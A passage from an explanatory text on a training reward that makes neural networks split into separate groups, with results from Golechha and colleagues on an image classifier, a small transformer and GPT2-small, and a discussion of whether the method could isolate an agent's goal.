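and one input and one output in each group, it is $18/20 = 0.9$.

Ordinary training does little to separate the groups. In a network trained to classify photographs, the best division into two groups the researchers found had a clusterability of about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division. With the added reward, a small transformer solved an arithmetic task completely while its clusterability reached the maximum of 1. In GPT2-small, a language model, fully separating every layer reduced performance, so the effect on performance depends on the network and the task.

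The groups also specialised. In the photograph classifier, one group could identify trucks on its own, and the network could no longer identify them when that group was switched off. In the language model, one or two of the four groups were usually enough for a correct prediction, while a model trained without the reward often needed three or four.

Golechha and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning agents, and their method does not ensure that a group corresponds to a goal. A key agent trained this way might divide its network by colour, but it might equally separate turning from walking, as another agent trained with a connection cost separated horizontal from vertical movement. The penalty also discourages the connections that a goal representation needs to reach skills in other groups. A designer who wanted the goal in a particular group would have to exempt those connections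 and use something like gradient routing to control what each group learned.
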